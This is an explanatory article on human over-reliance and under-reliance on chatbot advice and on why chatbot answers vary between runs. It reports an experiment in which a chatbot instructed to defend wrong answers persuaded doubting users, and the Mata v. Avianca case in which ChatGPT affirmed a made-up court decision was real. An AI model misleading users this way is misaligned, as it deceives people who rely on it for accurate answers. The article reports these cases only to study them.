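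In the trip task, people with high over-reliance scores pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. People with low scores pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. The link between pasting and over-reliance is partly built into the measure, because anyone who pastes a paragraph containing a false price also submits the false price. In both the article and the trip tasks, some people with low scores read the task page closely before they turned to the chatbot, and several said they had first formed a rough idea of their own answer. This pattern never appeared among people with high scores, and the way over-reliance was measured doesn't explain that difference as easily.

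In the survival task, people with high scores went back to the chatbot for each item they ranked, while those with low scores read its reply and then ranked the items themselves.

Nine people with high scores had doubts. They paused, then questioned the chatbot with objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its incorrect ranking, and they accepted it. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it "and it convinced me". The chatbot had been instructed to defend its mistakes. One without those instructions might have backed down, so the experiment probably made questioning a chatbot about its own answer look like a worse check than it usually is.

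The study shows only which behaviours went together, so it can't show that reading the task first protects people. Those who read carefully may have been more motivated or knowledgeable. Liu and colleagues also picked the patterns from 154 groups of similar behaviour that a computer had found, and some are based on very few people.

### When the chatbot is right

People can also do badly because they fail to use good advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 UK adults each read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man's sudden severe headache. They chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command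 R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an LLM did no worse at choosing the right action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using one.

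Some of the loss happened because people never gave the chatbots the necessary facts. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message left out important information in 16. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those.

The rest of the loss came after the chatbot had replied. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, depending on the model, yet fewer than 34.5% of final answers contained one. So people left out the relevant condition in nearly half or more of the conversations that produced one. They had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions, typically about two per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. They were poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones,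 so they under-relied on the chatbot when they dropped right suggestions and over-relied on it when they kept wrong ones.

The three models date from 2024. Newer ones have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, since GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario. A newer chatbot would help more if its questions were better and its answers made clear which possibility mattered most. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will lead to better results for users.

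*To Rely or Not to Rely* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) provides a cleaner measure of under-reliance. The researchers recruited 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice was right. The researchers counted only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice, so they would not mistake prior agreement for reliance.

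With ordinary advice, people rejected 34% of the chatbot's right answers and accepted 56% of its wrong ones. Whenever they rejected a right answer, they missed a chance to correct their own wrong first answer. Across all the versions of the advice that the researchers tested, people's accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the chatbot had it.

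Such figures miss some under-reliance because people don't always ask the chatbot. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, people rejected only 7.3% of the right answers they asked for. Yet they got 29% of the puzzles wrong when a right answer was available in the chat window, mainly because they often left it closed. That may have been sensible with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, but with one that was nearly always right, it would have led to many avoidable mistakes.

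### Why the percentages differ so much

Bo and colleagues also had people estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a photographed jar. People then saw the chatbot's estimate and could revise their own. Because people often move only part of the way towards a number, the researchers had to decide how much movement counts as reliance. They reported results for three definitions, and the choice of definition can make a large difference. The table shows these results alongside those for the other tasks. All the figures are for people who received ordinary advice, with no time limit, warning or bonus scheme designed to change how they used it.

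| Task | What counts as accepting the advice | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, Shaw and Nave, first experiment | Giving the chatbot's answer after consulting it | 80% | 7% |
| Puzzles, second experiment | The same | 75% | 20% |
| Puzzles, third experiment | The same | 80% | 12% |
| Logic questions, Bo and colleagues | Switching to the chatbot's answer | 56% | 34% |
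| Jar estimates, Bo and colleagues | Moving towards its figure at all | 85% | 9% |
| Jar estimates | Moving more than halfway | 61% | 20% |
| Jar estimates | Moving all or nearly all the way | 32% | 53% |

The last three rows describe the same people making the same estimates. Depending on the definition, they accepted most of the bad advice or rejected most of the good advice. For the jars, "right" means closer to the true number than the person's own estimate. A figure for over-reliance therefore means little without its definition and the matching figure for under-reliance.

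Which mistake is more common also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. Researchers make chatbots wrong about half the time because otherwise they would need far more participants to see how people handle errors. Suppose people accept 79.8% of wrong answers and reject 7.3% of right ones, as in the first puzzle experiment. If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, they accept 399 wrong answers and reject about 37 right ones. If only 50 are wrong, they accept about 40 wrong answers and reject about 69 right ones. With the more accurate chatbot, people reject more right answers than they accept wrong ones, even though both rates are unchanged.

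In that experiment, access to the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25.2 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, people would do better with the chatbot than without it as long as it was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

The effects may well change with the error rate. People have reason to become suspicious when every second answer contains an error, but little reason to check the next answer after fifty good ones in a row. Over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong answers that people accept, could therefore be higher in daily life than in the laboratory, even though far fewer answers are wrong.

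Low stakes may make people less careful in a study than they would be otherwise. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues earned an average bonus of seven cents, and nobody in the medical study was actually ill. A person with a real headache might read the chatbot's reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to. Researchers also often limit checking. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult other sources, and Liu and colleagues allowed search engines for planning the trip but not for the summary.

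The type of error also changes with the model. GPT-3.5 confused two measurements of a car, and GPT-4o gave wrong answers to the puzzles only because the researchers told it to. Today's chatbots would rarely get either task wrong. Developers have removed many of the obvious errors, so the remaining ones are fewer and probably harder to spot. The older experiments are a reasonable guide to how people treat an error they can't see, but not to how often they will encounter one.

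### Invented cases in court

Trained professionals have also accepted wrong answers outside the laboratory, in work with real stakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited several court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

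Many others have made the same mistake since. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about it. By the end of 2025 the database contained about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 12 October 2026, the legal technology company Vaquill (2026) counted 2,184 cases in it, about three times as many, including 1,492 in the United States.

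Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes a case when a court has found or implied that a party relied on invented material, usually a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. It leaves out cases where invented material was only alleged, but includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged and never confirmed. The database misses some cases because it depends partly on people sending in examples. The large American share may partly reflect where people look.

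The count can't be turned into a rate of over-reliance, because nobody knows how many lawyers and litigants received an invented case from a chatbot, looked it up and deleted it before it reached a court. The count could also rise while people become more careful, if enough more people use chatbots or judges get better at finding fakes. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that the lawyers in a sample of 114 cases overwhelmingly worked alone or at small firms. These lawyers may have less help with checking, but the pattern may also reflect how common small firms are.

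A lawyer can check whether a decision exists by searching for it in a legal database, which takes a few minutes and catches nearly every invented case. Strikingly, some lawyers skipped this check even though they risked a court sanction and their client's case. But finding a decision in the database doesn't show that the brief describes it accurately.

AI errors in legal filings also harm people other than the filer. The news report *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes New York judge Linda Kevins, who warned in January 2026 that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the opposing side. They can also damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on decisions they never wrote. Some courts now explicitly require citations to be checked. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one US state's court rules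 that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

### Do warnings and pauses help?

If people accept wrong answers because they don't stop to think, a chatbot could be designed to make them do so. The experiment by Bo and colleagues was designed mainly to compare three ways of doing this against ordinary advice. The first added a warning that began "Remember to verify this information". The second coloured the words the model was least certain about. The third withheld the final answer and gave only the argument for it or the steps of a calculation, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves.

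The table shows the results for the logic questions. An asterisk marks a difference from ordinary advice that would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* below 0.05).

| Advice | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% |
| With a warning | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words coloured | 38%* | 48% |
| With the final answer withheld | 37%* | 42% |

Colouring the words and withholding the answer both reduced over-reliance, but people who saw these versions also seemed to reject more right answers, though those increases could be due to chance. On the jar estimates, however, withholding the answer clearly made people reject more good advice. Counting any movement towards the advice as acceptance, people accepted 57% of the bad advice instead of 85%, but rejected 33% of the good advice instead of 9%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice,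 relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate. Many apparently didn't think the last step of the calculation was worth doing and kept the number they had.

Whether withholding the answer helps depends on how often the advice is wrong. Withholding it prevented 28 mistakes for every 100 pieces of bad advice and caused 24 for every 100 pieces of good advice, meaning advice that was better than the person's own estimate. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, withholding the answer helps only when less than about 54% of the advice is good. If 90% is good, withholding the answer prevents 28 mistakes and causes 216 for every 1,000 pieces of advice. The case for withholding is stronger if acting on bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, as it might with a drug dose.

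The plain warning did best on the logic questions. It was the only version that appeared to reduce both kinds of mistake, and it added hardly any time. Neither reduction was significant alone, but the ratio of right answers accepted to wrong answers accepted improved from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). This ratio did not improve significantly on the jar estimates. One success among so many comparisons is weak evidence, and each participant saw the warning only four times. As Bo and colleagues point out, people who see the same sentence under every answer for months will probably stop reading it.

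None of the three designs made people's final answers significantly more accurate on either task. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly, so feeling sure wasn't a reliable sign that they had handled the advice well.

People may also rely less on a chatbot's wrong answers if they answer the question themselves first, because they then have something to compare with the chatbot's answer. Some of the careful participants in the study by Liu and colleagues seem to have done this unprompted. Bo and colleagues suspect that answering first reduces over-reliance, but they required it of everyone, so their experiment can't show how large the effect is. Even after answering first, the people who got ordinary advice accepted 56% of the wrong answers. Answering first is also of little use for a question such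 as when a museum opens, where a person has no answer to give.

Making people wait for the advice might give them time to think, and Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which short delays affected how people used AI. Shaw and Nave's second experiment instead limited some of its 485 participants to 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants accepted 72% of the chatbot's wrong answers, against 75% for people with unlimited time, so the limit made no clear difference to over-reliance. They followed fewer of its right answers (67% against 80%), but some may have run out of time. Since over-reliance was similar with and without the limit, a short enforced wait may not reduce it much unless people use the time to examine the answer.

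Their third experiment gave people a reason to do so. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for every correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They accepted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% for the other participants, and rejected 8% of its right answers, compared with 12%. Both differences were statistically significant, which makes this the clearest case here of a measure that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of making them more doubtful of everything.

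Without the chatbot, 64% of the participants with bonuses and feedback solved a puzzle correctly, compared with 42% of the others. Their better reasoning probably also helped them recognise the chatbot's bad answers. Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they accepted its answer more than half the time.

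## Why is a one-time answer hard to return to?

A chatbot's reply is a one-time answer because sending the same prompt again produces a new reply, not the old one. People often want to go back to a reply after they have acted on it. A patient may want to show a doctor what a chatbot wrote about a drug, or a student may need to cite the source of a definition. If the answer had come from a book or a web page, the doctor or teacher could usually open the same text.

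Even a short definition can change when a chatbot is asked for it again. Communications of the ACM's *The Challenge of Consistency in Generative AI* describes asking an AI tool called ScholarGPT repeatedly to define "stressor". ScholarGPT first defined it as a stimulus, event or condition. The second definition kept "event" but replaced "stimulus" and "condition" with "demand" and "circumstance", and the third covered anything that causes stress. The differences hardly matter in conversation, but a student who quotes one of these definitions can't expect a teacher to find it by asking the same question.

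### Random choices and rounding

A chatbot picks each word partly by chance, so two runs of the same question can diverge wherever the model has more than one likely continuation. Suppose an answer has ten such points, each with two options at 60% and 40%. Two runs make the same choice at any one point 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the choices are independent, the runs agree at all ten points only about once in 690 tries. If the options are instead at 99% and 1%, the runs agree at all ten 82% of the time. Real choices aren't independent, because the model bases each word on the words before it, so one different word can change the rest of the answer.

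A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance affects the choice of words. When developers set it to zero, the system always picks the most likely next word, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but often it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining differences to rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A chatbot's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one.

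These rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless, but they can change which word the model chooses when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on the model's probabilities and found it negligible for those close to 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore matters little when the model is almost certain of the next word.

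Engineers can make the servers add numbers in the same order every time, but this slows them down. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed repeatable output cut a server's speed by 56%, because every request in the batch had to use the slower method. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why companies mostly limit repeatable generation to debugging and verification.

### New searches for every run

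Many answers also depend on a web search, and the search can change even when the question stays the same. Researchers often measure the change with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the total number of distinct items across both. Suppose one answer recommends oats, eggs and yoghurt for breakfast, and another recommends eggs, yoghurt and nuts. They share two of four foods, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. The index ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. It can look low even for fairly similar lists. For example, two eight-item lists with six items in common score 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

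Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about US home internet to a small ChatGPT model through its API, which lets other programs use the model. For each question, the model wrote about four search queries, and the system retrieved 26 pages on average and cited three. When the researchers sent the same question twice on the same day, the overlap between the two runs was 0.027 for the queries and 0.15 for the cited pages. The system cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, so if the second search misses a page, the second answer can't cite it.

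In another study, changes to the web had little to do with such differences. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, repeated questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins on three services, sometimes every ten minutes. The cited sources varied, but a check found that most of the cited pages hadn't changed. Sielinski works for a company that measures which websites AI services cite, so the topics reflect what marketers want to know.

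### The model may not be the same

A company can send the same question to different models, such as a faster one when demand is high or a new version that it is testing on some users. People outside the company can see this only if the service reports which model it used. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) collected 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. All but four of the ChatGPT answers had the same model label. Most Gemini answers were labelled "Flash", 93 were labelled "3.5 Flash" and 46 had no label. Mixed labels had no consistent effect on how similar the answers were, so switching between labelled models was not an important cause of variation in that study. However, labels don't show a switch between versions that share a name.

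Companies also replace their models over time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a provider may install a new version under the same name unannounced. OpenAI warns developers that identical requests may give slightly different results over time, and supplies a "fingerprint" with each reply to help them notice changes to the system. Some changes are visible to everyone. When Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues tested ChatGPT for *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), logged-out users got GPT-5.3 Instant by default. By July 2026, the answers that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected from logged-out ChatGPT were labelled "gpt-5-5".

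Once a company retires a model, users can't ask it again, even if they recorded the exact version. But if the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it later.

Even the same model can answer differently depending on how it is accessed. Encarnación and colleagues put 401 multiple-choice questions to GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and through the API. On each route, they ran every question three times with web search on and three times with it off. With search on, only 4% of the web addresses cited for a question appeared in both the website's answers and the API's. Some of this difference is normal variation, because citations also change between runs on the same route. But answers to the same question also disagreed more often between the two routes than between repeated runs on either route. The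 website adds its own instructions and content rules, so a developer who tries to reproduce a user's answer through the API is not testing quite the same system.

### The user may not be the same either

Many chatbots can use a user's earlier conversations or saved preferences. Someone who has told a chatbot about a nut allergy may get a different recipe than a friend who types the same request, because the system also receives information about the allergy. The same person may get another recipe a month later, after the chatbot has stored more details.

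The best measurements of variation don't cover personalised answers, because Busch-Geertsema and colleagues and Encarnación and colleagues both collected answers without logging in. Encarnación and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Wang, Ho and Koyejo that compared logged-in users with the API on 13 prompts and found differences. That comparison can't show how much of the difference came from memory, since the app and the API also differ in other ways.

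### Pages change after the chatbot has read them

A user who returns to an answer and opens its links sees the pages as they are now. The chatbot may have read an earlier version, and that version may already have been out of date when the user asked. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on websites they controlled, asked AI services about the pages, then changed the pages and asked again. They could tell from the websites' records whether a service had fetched a new copy of a page or used a stored one.

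After a web page changed, OpenAI's API began to give updated answers within about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's APIs gave outdated answers for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service had fetched the new version, about 60% of its answers to follow-up questions still reflected the old one. When asked about 90 real homepages that change often, Anthropic's service used copies more than an hour old for 65% of its answers, and copies more than a week old for 7%. All three services also shared stored copies between customers, so one person's answer could depend on when someone else had last asked about the page.

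Of the four services tested through APIs, Anthropic's reported when it had fetched a page and the exact text it had retrieved, while OpenAI's, xAI's and Google's gave no time. Without the time, a user who finds that a page contradicts the answer can't easily tell whether the page has changed or the model got it wrong.

A service may also read only part of a page. The main tests covered three services, not including Google's, and none of them could read text that a page adds by running a program in the browser. xAI's service also read only the first half megabyte of long pages. So a person who opens the same link may see information the model never received, even if the page hasn't changed.

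### How much do the answers vary?

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes on questions that ask for lists, such as the main crops grown in the United States or five robot vacuum cleaners for homes with pets. They ran every combination of 200 questions, three services and two locations (Germany and the United States) 50 times, which produced 60,000 responses. The 50 runs of each combination usually took place within a few minutes, which left little time for models or web pages to change.

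Two answers to the same question list different items first 32% of the time. The table shows the results for each service. The last column gives the share of question-country pairs in which the first item changed at least once over the 50 runs.

| Service | Pairs of answers with a different first item | Average overlap of the lists | First item changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28% | 0.63 | 67% |
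| Gemini | 34% | 0.60 | 74% |
| Perplexity | 34% | 0.57 | 81% |
| All three | 32% | 0.60 | 74% |

An overlap of 0.60 means that the lists usually shared most of their items. When two answers began with different items, both items appeared in both lists in 41% of cases, so often the order had changed more than the content. But in 23% of cases, neither list included the other's first item. Someone who remembers only the top recommendation might then ask again and not find it in the new list.

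The services almost never repeated an answer word for word. Even Gemini, which did so most often, gave identical text in only about one pair of answers in 1,600. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, and for many of their questions several different lists would be reasonable. They also chose the questions to cover five topics equally, so the 32% is not an estimate for everything people ask.

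Long research reports seem to vary much more. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) sent Google's Deep Research the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times in April 2026. Deep Research searches the web at length and writes a report with citations, and these reports were typically about 5,300 words long. The researchers used language models to extract the names of organisations, hacker groups, software products and other things from each report, then compared all 45 pairs of reports.

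The median overlap between two reports was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. A typical report contained 162 different names and 79 addresses, so two reports of that size would share about 35 names and only about two addresses. Two reports were even less likely to connect the same name with the same source, and a typical pair shared four of these connections out of 678.

Countries and hacker groups recurred more often than software products and techniques, probably because fewer of them are well known. For most kinds of name, the tenth report still added new ones at about the same rate as the earlier reports, so ten runs were far from enough to show every name the system might mention. These results cover one question and one system, and Pykälä and Kaski don't claim that other systems vary as much. They also counted only exact matches of web addresses. Two addresses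 can lead to the same document, and two documents can support the same statement, so the reports may have agreed more in substance than the 0.01 suggests.

### How citations drift over weeks

Chen and Koudas asked each of the home internet questions daily for 90 days through the APIs. They divided the period into six two-week windows and counted how often the services cited each page. Some pages on a website were cited much more often than others, and the researchers calculated how much of this variation one window shared with another.

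| Service | Variation shared two weeks later | Variation shared ten weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

The 14% means that a page's popularity in the first window, relative to other pages on the same website, predicted little about its relative popularity ten weeks later. It is not the share of cited pages that were still online or that ChatGPT still cited. Perplexity's figures rest on fewer citations, because it cited nothing in 96% of its answers. Even two runs on the same day cite fairly different pages. Over many runs, some pages come up more often than others, but much of that pattern is gone after ten weeks.

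The questions were about a commercial market, where prices and offers change often, and the models were small. Citations about medieval history might change more slowly. But someone who asks a market question like these again in two months will probably see a different selection of pages, even if most of the original pages still exist.

### Does the variation come from searching or from writing?

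If most variation came from the search, saving the sources would make an answer much easier to repeat. The evidence on this differs between services. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, studied Reddit Answers, which answers questions using posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit. They sent it 10,000 questions three times, about five hours apart, and recorded which posts it listed as sources.

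For questions taken from large communities, 41.8% of pairs of runs retrieved exactly the same posts, and 89.6% of those pairs had nearly identical text. When the posts differed, only one in 8,657 pairs had nearly identical text. For smaller communities, only 24.6% of pairs retrieved the same posts, but 74.8% of the pairs that did had nearly identical text. Goyal and colleagues conclude that almost all the variation between runs comes from retrieval. A service that stored an answer and showed it again would produce a similar pattern, but they describe Reddit Answers as generating a new answer for each request.

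Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a much weaker connection. ChatGPT answers that shared more source websites were only slightly more alike. They scored the agreement between two ordered lists from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the items at the top. Even when two ChatGPT answers came from the same search query and cited the same websites, the average score was only 0.82. Perplexity is an even clearer case, because its lists had the lowest overlap of the three services even though its websites had an average overlap of 0.85. For 298 of the 400 combinations of question and country, it also used just one search query across all its runs.

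The studies may disagree partly because the researchers could see different things. Reddit Answers lists the individual posts it draws on, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared websites. Two answers that both cite the BBC may rely on different articles, and a service may read pages that it never displays. The systems may also differ in how much randomness they use when writing. Reddit Answers seemed to use very little, since the same posts nearly always led to the same text. The results suggest that randomness in writing matters more for Perplexity, but proving this would require a record of everything the model read.

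A list of links is therefore more useful for returning to an answer with some services than with others. Reddit Answers would probably give the same answer from the same posts, but a user can't make it retrieve those posts again. ChatGPT and Perplexity might give a different answer even if they used the same websites.

### What a saved chat keeps and what it leaves out

The simplest solution is to save the answer. A copy of the chat shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, but it is often not enough to explain why. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used a commercial data-collection service to record as much as they could, and their records still had gaps.

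| Needed to reconstruct an answer | What the researchers could record |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer | The full text from all three services |
| The model | A version label for ChatGPT, usually just "Flash" for Gemini, and nothing for Perplexity |
| The search queries | Those reported by ChatGPT and Perplexity, but none from Gemini |
| The pages the model read | Only the sources that each service displayed |
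| The temperature | Nothing from any service |

A user who copies a chat into a document usually saves less than this. The copy may lose the links, and it won't include any personal details the chatbot drew on from earlier chats.

*Children of AI* (Spennemann, 2023) found that many academic papers about ChatGPT quoted extracts from conversations without making the full text available, so readers couldn't judge whether the extracts were representative. The article recommends that researchers treat a conversation like the raw data of an experiment. They should record the model version and the date and time the conversation began and ended, save the complete text, and deposit it in a public archive or attach it to the paper. If they asked the chatbot to answer a question again, they should save every version and state which one they quote. Otherwise they could request ten answers and present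 the most convenient one as ChatGPT's answer.

Spennemann compares recording the time to the usual practice of giving the date an author consulted a web page. That date can help a reader find an archived copy of the page from about the same time. The time of a chatbot's answer shows roughly which system produced it, but the reader still depends on the author for the text. The protocol also doesn't cover the pages a chatbot found in a search. The record of an answer based on the web would need to list those pages too, preferably with copies saved at the time.

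Many chatbots let a user share a conversation through a link. Unlike a pasted copy, the shared text stays on the company's website, where the user can't quietly rewrite the chatbot's replies. But the link works only while the company hosts the conversation and the user leaves it public. The shared page also may not include the material the chatbot read.

The service doesn't keep a temporary chat in the user's history, so the user has no record to return to. Deleting an ordinary chat has the same effect unless the user has saved a copy elsewhere. The company may hold the data for longer, but that doesn't help a doctor or teacher who wants to see the answer. Spennemann warned that even conversations nobody deletes will eventually disappear as companies upgrade or reorganise their servers.

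People have good reasons to use temporary chats and to delete old ones. Someone who asks about a sexually transmitted infection or a debt may care much more about privacy than about being able to cite the answer. A full record of a personalised answer would make it easier for others to inspect, but it would also include the personal details behind the answer, which can make it unsafe to share.

### Private answers and public pages

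A Wikipedia article also changes, sometimes several times a day, but the changes are public. Its history page lists the saved versions with the date of each edit and the editor's name or other identifier. A reader can link to the version they used, and someone else can open it years later and compare it with the current one. Administrators can remove an article or hide a version, for example to protect someone's privacy, but most of the history stays open.

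This matters most when the text is wrong. Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year for a treaty. Once one reader corrects it, everyone who opens the article afterwards sees the right year, and anyone who disagrees can argue publicly on the article's discussion page. Now suppose a chatbot gives the wrong year to a thousand people in separate conversations. One of them notices and tells the chatbot, which then gives the right year. The other 999 conversations still contain the error, and the people who had them don't learn of the correction.

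The user can also report the mistake to the company, which may use such reports to improve later models. That could help people who ask in the future, but it doesn't correct the answers already given. Nobody outside the company can see how many people received the same wrong year, since each answer is in a private chat and may be worded differently.

Readers of a public page share the same text, so a person who knows better has somewhere to correct it. A chatbot that links to the page passes on some of this advantage, although its links may not support what it has written. Public pages are not always more accurate than a chatbot's answer, however. A reader may open a Wikipedia article just after someone has vandalised it, and an error in an obscure article can last for years because few people read it.

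### Web pages disappear too

Public web pages can disappear or change. Yorulmazlar (2026), in *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving*, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible by October 2023. Others remain at the same address with different content. When Yorulmazlar's former school in Tehran moved to a new web address, the old address redirected to the new site and the old contents were no longer visible, so a visitor might not realise that anything was missing.

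A page that stays online for several years can reach many readers, and any of them can save it. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, a public collection of saved web pages, lets people recover deleted pages and compare older versions. Yorulmazlar wrote a program that automatically submitted the school's pages to it. The program ran about 580 times between January and April 2026, using free tools and no server of its own. Nobody could do the same for other people's chats, because outsiders can't see them. Only the user or the company can preserve a private answer, and the user often has to realise it matters before deleting it.

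Archives have weaknesses too. The service that ran Yorulmazlar's program switched it off after 60 days without changes to the project, and Yorulmazlar didn't notice for 12 days. Major publishers have also begun to block the Wayback Machine, often because they fear that AI companies will use the archived copies for training. If this continues, news articles will become harder to recover, including those that chatbots relied on. A saved chat may then link to an article that has changed and has no archived copy.

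### Many factual answers stay the same

For many questions, a new answer is as good as the old one. Someone who asks for the capital of Australia will keep getting "Canberra", and the wording around it doesn't matter. The model assigns that answer a very high probability, so random choice and rounding are unlikely to change it. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that objective questions produced steadier lists than subjective ones, by about 0.2 on their scale from 0 to 1.

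Exam results can look even steadier. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) gave three models 993 true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about Scrum, a method for organising software projects. They ran each model five times with each of three prompt styles. For any one model and style, the best and worst runs differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, or roughly 2 to 16 questions.

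However, a model's total score can stay the same while its individual answers change. If the model gets ten questions right in one run and wrong in the next, but does the reverse on ten others, its score is the same in both runs. A person who asked one of those twenty questions would get a different answer the second time. Vilar and colleagues report total scores, so their results don't show how often this happened. They also warn that a model can be consistently wrong, so agreement between runs is only limited evidence that an answer is true.

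Encarnación and colleagues compared the answers to individual multiple-choice questions across three runs. Between 6% and 21% of the questions got at least one different answer, depending on the test, the route and whether web search was on. The questions dealt with social bias and safety, where the right choice is often less clear than in questions of plain fact, such as the name of a capital, so answers to factual questions would probably vary less. Still, giving the chatbot only a few options didn't make its choice fully repeatable.

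It is also hard to predict which answers will stay the same. In the study by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, differences between questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in how stable the lists were. But the features the researchers recorded, including topic, language, length and whether a question was subjective, explained only about a fifth of those differences.

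## Does asking again, or asking another chatbot, test the first answer?

People who can't judge a chatbot's answer often ask again. They can send the same question in a fresh chat, reply "Are you sure?" in the same chat, or ask a different chatbot. In a fresh chat, the model usually has no access to its first answer, so a second run shows whether that answer depended on chance. In the same chat, the new reply also depends on the first answer and on the user's doubt, so a changed answer may only mean that the model changes its answers easily when questioned. A different chatbot was trained differently and may not make the first one's mistake, but it may also have learned the same mistake from the same websites.

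### How much is a matching answer worth?

Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of question correctly 80% of the time, and a second run in a fresh chat gives the same answer as the first. If errors in the two runs were independent, both answers would be right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A question usually has many possible wrong answers, so suppose two wrong answers match one time in ten. The runs would then agree on a wrong answer 0.4% of the time, and a matching answer would be right with probability 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.004), or about 99%.

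However, both runs use the same trained model, so a mistake it has learned tends to come back. Suppose instead that a second run repeats a right answer 95% of the time and a wrong answer 70% of the time. The table shows what happens with 1,000 questions.

| First answer | Second run gives the same answer | Second run gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right (800) | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong (200) | 140 | 60 |

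The runs give the same answer to 900 questions, and that answer is right for 760 of them. A match therefore raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to 84%.

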